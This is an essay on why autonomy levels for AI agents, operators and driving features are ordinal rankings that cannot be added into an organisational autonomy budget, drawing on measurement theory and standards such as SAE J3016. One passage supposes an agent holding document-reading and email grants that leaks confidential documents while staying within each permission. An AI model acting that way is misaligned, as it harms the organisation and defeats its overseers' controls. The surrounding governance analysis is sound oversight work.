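# Autonomy levels for AI agents and why they cannot be added into a budget

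## Autonomy levels, grants and budgets

An autonomy level is a numbered category in a scheme that ranks systems by how much they do without a person. Several decades ago, human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, began ranking the automation of operators' tasks on scales of up to ten levels. SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry, ranks driving features from 0 to 5. More recent schemes, often with five levels, cover AI agents, which are software built around an AI model that acts through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment system.

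An organisation that runs many agents has to decide how much autonomy to allow each one and, eventually, how much to allow in total. Autonomy levels can serve as the unit for that total only if adding them is meaningful.

### Levels, grants and portfolios

An agent that answers customers' emails could have three levels of autonomy. At level 1 it drafts a reply, and a clerk edits and sends it. At level 2 it sends the reply itself after the clerk clicks "approve". At level 3 it sends without asking, and the clerk can read the log afterwards. Only the clerk's part changes between levels; the model, the mailbox and the customers may stay the same. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) likewise defines autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. It names five levels after the user's remaining role, from operator, who does the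 long-term planning, to observer, who can only read the activity log and press an emergency stop. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a high-autonomy agent as one that decides and executes on its own, and a low-autonomy agent as one that pauses for approval at frequent checkpoints.

An agent can have a high autonomy level and still be able to do very little. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day in the background without supervision but can only call a calculator. Conversely, an agent can have many tools but low autonomy because it keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback.

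A grant is one approved permission for an AI system to do a stated kind of task at a stated autonomy level. "The support agent may answer delivery questions by itself" is a grant. "The support agent may issue refunds once a clerk approves" is another, and the same agent can hold both. The level in a grant is the level the organisation permits, which may be well below what the agent could manage. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) calls this the "Allowed Autonomy Level" and ties it to the accountability that an organisation is willing to assume. The word "grant" is broader in access control, the branch of computer security that determines who may do what to which resource. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a grant as a policy decision that confers one or more permissions, with no autonomy level.

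Even a single agent can hold many grants. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage clusters of servers, sorts tools into four tiers (reading, proposing a change, making a change and deleting) and sets permissions for each tier in three environments (development, staging and production). An agent may read anywhere without asking. It may make changes freely in development, with a notification in staging, and only after approval in production. It needs approval to delete anything in development or staging, and may not delete in production. The agent therefore has eleven permissions at three degrees of autonomy.

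The portfolio is all the grants in force in one organisation at one time. Bain & Company's *Agentic AI Governance* advises firms to keep a central registry of every agent, with its permissions, degree of autonomy and owner. Such a registry is close to a written portfolio, but it doesn't set a limit on the portfolio. An autonomy budget is a limit on the whole portfolio, whereas an ordinary review tests each grant separately.

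### Why limit the whole?

A reviewer who approves a grant asks whether this permission is acceptable for this task. Nobody in that process is responsible for checking what the fortieth grant adds to the other thirty-nine. Parkinson and colleagues warn that individually reasonable additions can accumulate into an excess of authority. They cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which identities used only 1% of the permissions they held, and another vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts. The second figure covers prompts in the middle of a task, and a high approval rate may partly mean that most requests were harmless, but it is hard to read as evidence that case-by-case approval limits total authority.

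*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates fifty purchasing agents in one firm. Each may place supplier orders of up to $50,000, subject to a rate limit, and the firm tolerates $250,000 of exposure over a trading day. When a price alert makes buying immediately the sensible choice for every agent at once, each purchase passes its own check, but the firm exceeds its limit in all 300 runs, with exposure averaging 2.4 times the limit. The individual checks are enough to keep ten agents within the limit, but exposure reaches 9.7 times the limit with two hundred agents and 48 times with a thousand.

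Some of that growth comes from the set-up, since the limit stays fixed while the fleet grows a hundredfold, and a real firm would presumably revise one or the other. But the mechanism does not depend on the exact figures, because a check on one purchase does not include the running total. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler add a shared account that refuses any purchase whose charge would exceed the remaining budget, every run in the main comparison stays within the limit. The firm loses business as a result. With the budget set equal to the firm's tolerance, the account admits ordinary purchases but only 14% of those in the burst.

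Two grants can also be dangerous together, even in a small portfolio. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes an agent that may read confidential documents and send external email. It can leak the documents while using each permission exactly as approved. A cap on the total is a poor defence, because both grants may fit under any cap high enough to allow useful work. Muruaga's remedy is a list of forbidden combinations. The case for a budget therefore rests on the accumulation of grants, and an organisation that adopts one still needs other rules.

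### The simplest proposal: level points

Suppose a firm wants a limit by next month and has no loss data. The obvious move is to use the numbers that it already has. It charges each grant its level number, adds up the charges and refuses any new grant that would take the sum over a cap:

L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ ≤ B

Here L₁ to Lₙ are the levels of the n grants in force, and B is the budget. Numbers used this way are called level points.

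With the three email levels above and a cap of 10, the firm might hold four grants totaling 8 points: answering delivery questions at level 3, refunds at level 2, reminders about late invoices at level 2, and newsletter drafts at level 1. Letting an agent reorder stock by itself, at level 3, would bring the total to 11, so the firm refuses the request. The manager who wants it can free one point by putting the delivery answers back under approval, which brings the total to 10.

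The rule needs no new data, anyone can check the arithmetic, and managers can still decide where autonomy is worth most to them. But the rule also fixes exchange rates between autonomy levels that nobody in the firm has discussed. One agent that acts by itself uses as much of the budget as three that write drafts, regardless of what the agent does or what the drafts are about.

### What published budgets charge

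Several published proposals set budgets for agents, two of them under the name "autonomy budget". None of these adds autonomy levels.

ArkForge's *Agent Autonomy Budgets*, a vendor's blog post, counts decisions: an agent that has made seven of the ten decisions allowed for a task has used 70% of its budget. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* sets budgets for tool calls, changes per time window, model tokens and money spent. It also has a grid of autonomy tiers, but the tiers don't enter the budgets. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), on software development with agents, proposes an "Agentic Autonomy Budget" that limits money, risk and human attention, but not autonomy itself. A plan for a task has to fit within all three limits. Among candidate plans, the organisation prefers the one with the highest expected value after subtracting cost, expected loss from failure and human attention, each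 multiplied by a weight that the organisation chooses.

Other proposals budget for possible damage. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a budget in which each action counts as a cautious estimate of the loss that would probably remain after every attempt at recovery. For the simulated purchases, this is 52% of the order's value. Muruaga gives each resource a "blast radius" weight between 0 and 1 and keeps a running total against a ceiling, with separate ceilings on such things as irreversible effects and the depth of delegation. The one mechanism that limits autonomy levels themselves is the "autonomy certificate" of Feng and colleagues, in which an outside body certifies the highest level at which a given agent may operate. The certificate sets a maximum for one agent and does not involve adding levels together.

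Parkinson and colleagues come closest to assigning points to levels. They start from ordered classes of access, like those software platforms already use, and suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing, and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or permissions. The system adds the weights of all the extra grants an agent holds and multiplies the sum by a factor that rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. It deducts the result each minute from a budget that refills over time. In their worked example, permission to read a repository's code uses 1.5 units per minute (a weight of 1 times a factor of 1.5). Permission to read and write it uses 12, because the weights sum to 4 and the factor doubles to 3. The budget holds 600 units and regains 5 a minute.

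Parkinson and colleagues' proposal turns a ranking into numbers, adds them and caps the total. The important difference from level points is that its classes rank what an agent may do to a resource, while an autonomy level ranks how little a person is involved. The researchers call the cost a "resistance signal" that administrators define, and deny that it measures privilege or estimates loss. In their view, the absolute values of the weights are arbitrary, although their order need not be, and the choice of weights changes how much exposure a given budget allows. They offer a design with an illustrative simulation and leave open how well it would work in practice.

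Budgets of this kind are older than AI agents. As Parkinson and colleagues recount, a 2004 report by JASON, a scientific advisory group to the US government, proposed risk tokens for access to secret documents. It tied one token to the risk of giving an average person with Secret clearance one day's on-screen access to one document. Even if that risk is hard to estimate, it gives the token a meaning that an autonomy-level point lacks, and one can ask whether some other access is worth two tokens.

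The level-points budget is therefore a hypothetical example. It combines an existing ranking with an existing form of accounting, and a busy risk committee could quickly come up with it.

### What kind of number is a level?

Psychologists have long worried about adding quantities that may not be additive. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation can be measured, and its members still disagreed in their final report of 1940. One member argued that a quantitative law about the intensity of sensation is meaningless until someone defines what it means to add sensations. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) answered that the dispute was about the word "measurement". He argued that people assign numbers under different rules, and that the useful question is how far the numbers can be changed and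 still serve their purpose.

A coding assigns a number to each level. The email agent's levels could be coded as 1, 2, 3 or as 1, 4, 9. A recoding changes these numbers, and it is permitted if it keeps all the information the scale really carries. Stevens sorted scales into four types by which recodings they permit.

| Scale | Example | Permitted recoding | What stays true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football players' shirts | Any exchange that gives different things different numbers | Same or different |
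| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any change that preserves the order | Also higher or lower |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | Multiply by a positive constant and add a constant | Also which differences are equal |
| Ratio | Length | Multiply by a positive constant | Also ratios, and which of two totals is larger |

Each row permits fewer recodings than the row above it, and so supports more statements. Four metres is twice as long as two metres, and the ratio is the same in feet. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as ten, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Counts behave like lengths, and Stevens puts the counting of eggs and pennies first among the ratio scales. The number of grants at a given level is also a count, so any doubt about level points concerns the level numbers themselves.

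Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, turned the idea into a test for statements. A statement that uses measured numbers is empirically meaningful only if no permitted recoding changes whether it is true. "The sun has at least ten times the mass of the earth" passes the test, but "The mass of the sun is greater than a million" fails because its truth depends on the unit. According to *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, which quotes the measurement theorist Roberts, the test is already implicit in Stevens's treatment of recodings.

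"Meaningless" is a technical term here. A statement that fails the test may be intelligible, but its truth depends on a choice of numbers that nothing in the scale justifies.

Suppes also gives an example with ordinal test scores, which only rank people. A psychologist wants to say that whoever has the higher score per year of age is more intelligent. One child aged 7 scores 3, and another aged 12 scores 7. The ratios are about 0.43 and 0.58, so the older child is ahead. But because the scores only rank the children, the psychologist may replace the 3 with a 6, which is still below 7. The ratios are then about 0.86 and 0.58, which puts the younger child ahead even though nothing about the children has changed.

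The same test applies to the email agent. "Sending by itself is a higher level than sending after approval" is true whether the levels are coded 1, 2, 3 or 1, 4, 9. "The step from approval to sending alone is as large as the step from drafting to approval" is true under the first coding and false under the second. If the levels are only ordinal, no fact about the agent or the clerk makes either coding the right one, so a sum of level points depends on an arbitrary choice of coding. Statisticians have long disputed whether a scale's type should dictate which calculations a researcher may do, and Velleman and Wilkinson criticize that idea in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, but the dispute is about what follows from a scale's type.

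Stevens identifies a scale's type by which changes it can undergo and still serve its purpose. If someone can add a constant to every value, it is not a ratio scale. If someone can square or cube the values, it is not an interval scale either. If any two values can change places, it is nominal. The email levels are ordinal because they still work when squared, since a clerk who reads "level 9" in place of "level 3" has the same duties as before, but not when two levels are swapped. That example is invented, however, and covers one clerk and one task. The published schemes rank the work of machine operators, drivers and users of agents, sometimes several things at once, and a scheme that mixes several rankings might not yield one consistent order. A scheme that based its levels on something countable, such as minutes of human attention per task, might support more than an order. Which of the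 four types of scale do the published autonomy levels form, and what may an organisation then do with the numbers?

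## What automation levels for operators and drivers rank

Whether a scheme's numbers are nominal or ordinal depends on what the scheme ranks. A short description such as "how much the machine does by itself" is not enough, because the level definitions often rank something narrower, or several things in turn.

### Ten levels for operators

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, considered how a person at the surface and a computer might share the control of an underwater vehicle. They listed ten "levels of automation", which is the usual human-factors term for autonomy levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, printed a shorter version, which runs roughly as follows:

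1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
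10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

The list ranks different things at different levels. The first four levels rank how far the computer narrows the person's choice. Levels 5, 6 and 7 differ in consent. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, at level 6 it acts unless the person objects, and from level 7 upwards it always acts without permission. Levels 7 and above mostly rank what the person finds out.

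The email agent's levels 1, 2 and 3 would be levels 4, 5 and 8 on this list. Level 3 would be level 8 because the clerk can read the log but gets no report. The two steps are the same size on the firm's scale, but on the older list the first is one level and the second is three. The second step is larger only because Sheridan and Verplank distinguished two arrangements, a veto period and a compulsory report, that the firm had no reason to name. The difference between two level numbers may therefore show little more than how many categories someone chose to put between them.

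*Level of Automation Effects on Performance, Situation Awareness and Workload in a Dynamic Control Task* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) defines ten levels by dividing the control of a system into four functions: monitoring the system, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. Each level assigns each function to the human, the computer, or both.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
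|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2 Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3 Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4 Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5 Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6 Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7 Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
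| 8 Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9 Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10 Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The explicit assignments show that the computer's share doesn't grow at three of the nine steps between levels. From level 3 to level 4, the computer starts helping to generate options, but the human takes back part of the implementing. From level 6 to level 7, the computer takes over generating options but gives up its part in selecting one. From level 7 to level 8, the computer takes over selecting, but the human again helps generate options. Whether level 7 is "more automated" than level 6 depends on whether generating options matters more than selecting one, which can't be determined from the table.

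Endsley and Kaber tested the levels on a simulated control task and found that performance did not simply rise or fall with the level number. While the automation worked, people did best when the computer carried out their decisions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the decisions themselves recovered less well. Performance was worse when the human and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

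Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replaced the single rank with a profile of four levels. They noted that the 1978 list mainly concerns decisions and actions, while much automation only gathers or processes information. They therefore assigned a separate level to each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Their example was a US system for intercepting ballistic missiles, which was highly automated in the first three functions but left a person to execute the action.

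It may be impossible to rank two profiles against each other. Suppose one system gathers information with almost no human help but leaves every choice to the operator, while another relies on the operator for information and then chooses by itself. Each is more autonomous on one function, so ranking them overall requires someone to decide how much each function counts, which is a judgement about what matters to the organisation.

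### Do the costs rise evenly?

An even step size might still be a reasonable approximation if the harm from automation rose by about the same amount at each step. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) come closest to testing this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, which combines 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They define a higher degree as automation that reaches a later one of the four functions or does more within a function. They examined routine performance, performance when the automation fails, workload, and situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what is going on).

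As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, though the effect on workload was less clear. Situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. These losses were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions, for example from telling an operator which valve is leaking to also recommending closing it.

If that pattern is right, the steps are uneven, and a coding of 1, 2, 3, 4 makes the step across the boundary too small relative to the others. But 18 experiments divided among four outcomes are better evidence for where a jump lies than for how large it is, so a firm could not calculate a step size from them. The jump may also fall outside the firm's scheme. All three levels of the email agent are above the boundary, since even an agent that only drafts has already picked a reply. An agent that only sorted the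 mail by urgency would be below it, and the firm's scheme has no level for such an agent.

Even the general pattern is in dispute. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, did not find the expected trade-offs among professional operators in a simulated nuclear control room. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied that the study did not properly test their claim. Until that disagreement is resolved, the location of the jump is a plausible finding from controlled experiments that may not hold for an experienced crew or for a clerk supervising an email agent.

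### The dispute about levels

Some researchers think the field would be better off without levels. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the department stop using them. It considered them often counterproductive because they focus attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together. It instead proposed a framework in which designers decide how to divide each function between people and machines, and the division can change with the mission phase and the rank of the people involved.

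Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) list the idea that autonomy has one dimension as the first myth in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. They separate self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without outside help, from self-directedness, the freedom to act without outside control. A space probe that keeps itself running for months but waits for every command from Earth has a good deal of self-sufficiency and very little self-directedness. A single level would have to average the two or ignore one.

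Miller argues in *The Risks of Discretization* (2018) that even a well-made scheme loses detail a designer may need when it divides the relation between a person and a machine into a few levels. For instance, two email agents could both require approval, but one clerk might read each reply for two minutes while another clicks through fifty in the same time. Jamieson and Skraaning went further in *Levels of Automation in Human Factors Models for Automation Design* (2018). They doubted that level-based models have helped people design automation for complex work, and suggested that the field might consider dropping them.

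The defenders reply that designers must still decide whether the machine will recommend, ask or act, and that a level describes this decision. Endsley argues in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018) that experiments have shown the choice affects operators' workload, awareness and ability to recover from failures. Wickens argues in *Automation Stages and Levels, 20 Years After* (2018) that the four functions and their levels are a useful simplification because they have organised the research and yielded testable predictions.

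The critics seem to be right that one number is a poor description of a system. Wickens, one of the defenders, was among the first to say so, having helped write the paper that replaced the single rank with a profile. The defence requires only that the levels put design options in a useful order, perhaps with a boundary at which the consequences change. Adding levels would also require the distance between levels 2 and 3 to equal the distance between levels 3 and 4. Even the strongest advocates of levels don't claim this, and none of these arguments gives a reason to believe it.

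### Five tests for a driving feature

The most widely used scheme is for driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, defines six levels for features that do part or all of the driving on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged.

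SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (J3016, 2014) builds on five levels published by BASt, Germany's federal highway research institute, and adds a sixth at the top. In an interview reported in Auto.cz's *Autonomní řízení úrovně 5 je utopie, víme to od začátku, říká inženýr*, the automation engineer Gabriel Seiberth calls that top level the taxonomy's logical upper limit and says nobody meant it as a goal for carmakers. The first edition defined only the three highest levels in detail. Later revisions defined the other levels in detail and added more and more explanations of points that readers kept misunderstanding.

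Five yes-or-no tests determine the level of a feature in the 2021 edition:

| Level | Handles steering or speed | Handles both at once | Also watches the road and responds | Also handles the fallback | Works only in limited conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No driving automation | No | No | No | No | Not applicable |
| 1 Driver assistance | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| 2 Partial driving automation | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
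| 3 Conditional driving automation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 High driving automation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 Full driving automation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The fallback is the response needed when the system fails or is about to leave the conditions it was built for. It means either carrying on driving or bringing the car to a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder. At Level 3 a person does this, and may look away from the road but must respond when the system alerts them. At Level 4 the system does it, and the person may be asleep. The conditions in the last column are the operational design domain: the road types, speeds, weather, lighting and places in which the manufacturer designed the feature to work.

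The level numbers seem to add up in one case. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) note in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* that adaptive cruise control, which handles speed, is Level 1, and so is lane-keeping assistance, which steers. (This is true only of lane-keeping systems that steer continuously, because SAE excludes those that merely nudge the car back into its lane.) With both switched on, the car is at Level 2 because it meets the second test in the table, which is whether the system handles steering and speed together. Two features that both control speed would not make Level 2, and no combination of two Level 2 features makes Level 4 unless something in the car also monitors the road and handles the fallback.

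One car can also have features at several levels. SAE International describes a vehicle with Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 automated parking. These levels add up to 10, but from the driver's point of view the features engage one after another, so the total doesn't describe anything the car does.

### Levels are assigned

Under clause 8.2 of the standard, the manufacturer assigns a feature's level as a statement of what the design is meant to do. The level depends on the roles the manufacturer expects the system and the person to play, whatever they do in practice. No complete set of tests can establish the level, so an inspector could not determine it by carrying out the five tests on a track.

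In SAE International's examples, a feature's level does not change the way a measurement might. A Level 5 feature remains at Level 5 when it encounters a road it can't handle. If the user of a Level 3 feature falls asleep, the feature remains at Level 3 and the user is still officially the person ready to take over. A prototype designed for Level 4 keeps that level during road tests, even though a test driver watches it throughout.

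These rules are sensible for naming a design, since a feature that changed level whenever something went wrong would be hard to regulate or describe. They are less suitable for accounting, because a budget built on assigned levels reflects only the intended division of work. If the clerk who should approve the email agent's replies stops reading them, the grant remains at level 2 and the total stays the same, even though the agent is now effectively acting by itself.

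A small change in a person's duties can change the level even if the car behaves the same way nearly all the time. A feature that relies on a remote person to handle the fallback, however rarely, is Level 3, and it can be Level 4 only if it never does. The difference between Levels 3 and 4 was a main subject of the 2021 revision, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021).

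### Is the scale really nominal?

Clause 8.3 is headed "Level Assignments are Nominal, Rather than Ordinal, and are Never Fractional". If the levels were nominal in Stevens's sense, their numbers would only be labels, and driving levels could not be added as points.

J3016 fails Stevens's test for a nominal scale because its numbers are not interchangeable. If SAE swapped the numbers 2 and 4, the phrase "Levels 3 to 5", which the standard uses for systems that do all of the driving while engaged, would include a feature that needs constant supervision and exclude one that needs none. The standard also refers to the "lower two" and "upper three" levels that involve automation, and to a feature being "demoted" from Level 5 to Level 4. SAE's list of changes to the German levels includes distinctions that provide for a "step-wise progression".

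The table of tests shows that the levels are ordered, at least by what the system is responsible for while it is engaged. Up to Level 4, each level keeps the system's tasks from the level below and adds one. From Level 4 to Level 5, the tasks stay the same and the limits on conditions disappear. In Endsley and Kaber's assignments, by contrast, three of the steps do not keep all the system's tasks from the level below.

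In the text beneath the heading, SAE claims only that the numbers do not imply a hierarchy of merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment. This is right. Deployment has not followed the numbers. SAE notes that Level 4 vehicles have run for decades as airport shuttles on enclosed courses, while UA.News' *Mercedes to focus on Level 2 and Level 4 systems* dates the first US approval of a carmaker's Level 3 system to 2023. The same report, which relays a Motor1 article, describes Mercedes-Benz turning away from Level 3 to work on more capable Level 2 features now and Level 4 after 2030. The numbers don't simply track sophistication either. Seiberth regards Level 3 as a different kind of system from Level 2, with its own hardware, data and safety requirements, so a company can't get there just by extending what it has.

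The levels also don't rank risk. SAE warns that it would be wrong to call a feature unsafe because it doesn't meet the definition of Level 4. A higher level shifts work from the person to the system, and whether that makes an accident more likely depends on how well each of them does the work, which the standard doesn't measure.

The heading of clause 8.3 is therefore too strong, but it helps readers avoid the mistake of treating the levels as a ranking of merit or risk. The levels are ordered only by the tasks the system performs. An organisation can use that order to limit how much it hands over to machines, but it needs information that the levels do not contain to limit expected harm.

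The six levels also involve only three roles for the person. While a feature is engaged, the person drives at Levels 1 and 2, is ready to take over at Level 3, and is a passenger at Levels 4 and 5. The person drives at Level 0 too, so a scheme based only on roles would have three ranks.

### Two axes in one number

SAE International acknowledges in section 6 of the standard that the system's role is independent of the conditions in which it performs that role. Cruise control is Level 1 whether it works only at low speeds, only at high speeds, or at any speed. SAE says the taxonomy collapses role and conditions into one set of levels "for simplicity".

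SAE compares two vehicles to show that its levels don't measure how difficult a system is to build. One is a Level 4 shuttle that follows a fixed course, protected from the weather and separated from other traffic by barriers. The other has a Level 3 feature that drives on open roads, where it has to cope with pedestrians, other drivers and bad weather. The shuttle performs one more task because it handles its own fallback, but SAE considers the Level 3 feature significantly harder to build.

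The shuttle ranks higher on the first axis, and the Level 3 feature ranks higher on the second, the driving conditions. The level number reflects only the first axis, so a budget in level points would count each shuttle as 4 and each open-road feature as 3. Ten shuttles would use 40 points and ten open-road features 30. A transport authority could perhaps defend those figures if it cared only about how many vehicles run without a person ready to take over. They are hard to take seriously as a measure of what might go wrong on public roads, because vehicles that meet no other traffic use more points than vehicles that do. This does not prove that the Level 3 feature is riskier, since a system that is hard to build may be safe to ride in, but the total omits driving conditions, which anyone assessing the risk would want to know.

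Mercedes-Benz's Level 2 system takes part in far more driving than its Level 3 system did, but it still requires the driver to watch the road. The Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, worked only on certain roads and at speeds up to about 40 mph, which made it useful mainly in slow traffic. The Level 2 system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, is meant to help from the start of a trip to its destination, in cities and on highways, with lane changes, turns, intersections and traffic lights. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that its US launch begins with an early-access programme in selected Californian cities in December 2026.

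SAE's remedy is to require both a level and an operational design domain for an accurate description of any feature at levels 1 to 4. It calls the pair a usage specification. A grant, as defined earlier, similarly states a kind of task alongside a level. An organisation that records its grants properly therefore already has the kind of task in its register, but loses that information when it adds up the levels.

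Levels 0 and 5 are the only levels without a limited domain. Level 5 means driving anywhere in the region, and in any conditions, that a typically skilled human could manage. The step from Level 4 to Level 5 therefore widens the domain by adding places and weather in which the system can work, whereas the step from Level 3 to Level 4 removes a duty from a person. Scoring each step as one point treats them as equal amounts of a common quantity, but J3016 names no such quantity.

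### The 2026 edition

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the current edition of J3016, appeared on September 20 and runs to 52 pages, eleven more than its predecessor. The six numbers remain, but SAE has replaced the short names:

| Level | Name in 2021 | Descriptor in 2026, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | No driving automation |
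| 1 | Driver assistance | Support for steering or speed, with continual supervision by the driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Support for steering and speed, with continual supervision by the driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Automated driving under defined conditions; a human must drive after an alert or an evident malfunction |
| 4 | High driving automation | Automated driving under defined conditions; no human driving needed to mitigate risk |
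| 5 | Full driving automation | Automated driving under all conditions in which humans can drive; no human driving needed |

The old names for Levels 2, 4 and 5, "partial", "high" and "full", sounded like amounts of the same thing. The new descriptors mostly describe what the person still has to do. This continues a longer shift in the standard. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for its tenth anniversary, describes how J3016 began with common technical terms and later expanded to recognise the human roles. SAE cautions that the descriptors do not define the levels, and it now states in the scope that the document is not a safety standard.

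It is unclear whether clause 8.3 survives in this edition. The public description does not include the wording of section 8, so anyone citing the clause as current would need to check the full standard. The levels evidently still combine two axes, since the descriptors for Levels 3 to 5 include both the human's duties and the conditions. The order of the system's tasks is also unchanged, so the case against adding the level numbers does not depend on whether SAE still calls them nominal.

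### "Level 2+"

Clause 8.3 of the 2021 edition also forbids fractional levels, such as 2.5 or 4.7. A Level 3 feature that can usually stop the car safely by itself is not a "partial" Level 4. The clause forbids fractions because a level assigns tasks strictly to the system or to the person, and a fraction would leave it unclear who has the task.

Manufacturers nevertheless use labels that resemble fractions of a level. Kim and colleagues reproduce promotional material from the suppliers ZF and Mobileye for "L2+" systems, which typically let drivers take their hands off the wheel, and Auto.cz also mentions "2++". All of these systems are Level 2 because the driver must keep watching the road. Kim and colleagues point out that the plus suggests the system is nearly at Level 3.

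The label does meet a real need. TechRadar's *Tesla forced to rename 'misleading' Full Self-Driving technology* describes BMW's Symbiotic Drive, which will handle turns, right of way, roundabouts and lane changes in cities. Simple cruise control combined with lane centring on a motorway is at the same level, and a buyer would reasonably want to tell the two apart. But they differ in the range of situations in which they can help, and that difference falls mostly on the axis that J3016 leaves out of the level number. Adding roundabouts to a Level 2 system brings it no nearer to Level 3, since the test for Level 3 is whether the driver may stop watching. A firm that scored such a system at 2.5 points would be adding half a point for capability to a scale that measures supervision.

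A plus sign may even affect safety if drivers read it as permission to pay less attention. Kim and colleagues cite a survey, taken before the first car with a Level 3 system entered the European market, in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. The survey doesn't show that level numbers caused the mistake, and product names containing words like "pilot" are at least as likely a cause. Kim and colleagues' own evidence comes from a workshop with seven experts and examples from advertising, media and owners' manuals, so it can't show how common any particular reading is. It does illustrate that people treat higher levels as more advanced or more desirable, contrary to clause 8.3.

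Kim and colleagues recommend separating the system's capabilities and operating conditions from the human's role and responsibilities, and reconsidering the use of numbered levels. They suggest replacing the numbers with names such as "assisted driving" and "supervised automation". A regulator could still require more evidence for one named category than for another, or cap the number of vehicles in a category. Using names would also remove the temptation to add levels together, because names can't be summed.

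## What autonomy levels for AI agents rank

Autonomy schemes for AI agents have no common standard like J3016. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that the field has no agreed way to classify or measure an agent's autonomy. In one scheme, level 3 means a person signs off on the agent's work. In another, it means the agent does most tasks by itself, and in a third, it means the agent asks its user for advice.

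### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues illustrate their levels by keeping one agent fixed and changing only what its user does. The agent can operate a computer through its graphical interface, browse the web, run code and write documents. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
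|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises reports on request, completes lines of code | Plans and runs the whole project |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads and summarises reports | Edits the plan, keeps the data analysis, can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks which topics to explore further | Comments, pauses the agent or requests changes, but may have no way to take over |
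| 4 | Approver | Chooses its own sources and data, and asks only for passwords and a few approvals | Says in advance which actions need approval, then resolves blockages |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report with its own analysis and charts | Reads the log or switches the agent off |

The levels rank how much the agent involves its user, and the order is mostly convincing. But one kind of involvement can decrease without the others. A coding agent could let its user edit any file at any time, yet ask the user only to approve risky commands. Feng and colleagues list the controls that each level must have, and this agent has those of both level 2 (collaborator) and level 4 (approver).

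The steps between levels also differ in how much they change. Feng and colleagues imagine a safety test in which a level 5 agent earns money by itself and a level 4 agent fails to. They argue that the two pose similar risks if the level 4 agent would succeed after one simple approval from its user. The step from level 1 to level 2 changes much more, because the agent starts to share the planning and to work on tasks of its own.

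Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, whether human or AI. If a level 5 agent operates a level 1 agent, the level 1 agent has a closely involved user, but no person is involved in its work. An organisation that wants to use the level as a measure of human oversight would first have to trace each request back to a person.

### Is autonomy a design decision?

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability and its environment. Their running example makes this plausible, since all five versions use the same model and tools. However, developers have more freedom to lower autonomy than to raise it. They can always add a stop, but if they remove the stops from an agent that cannot do the job, it will still fail, now without supervision.

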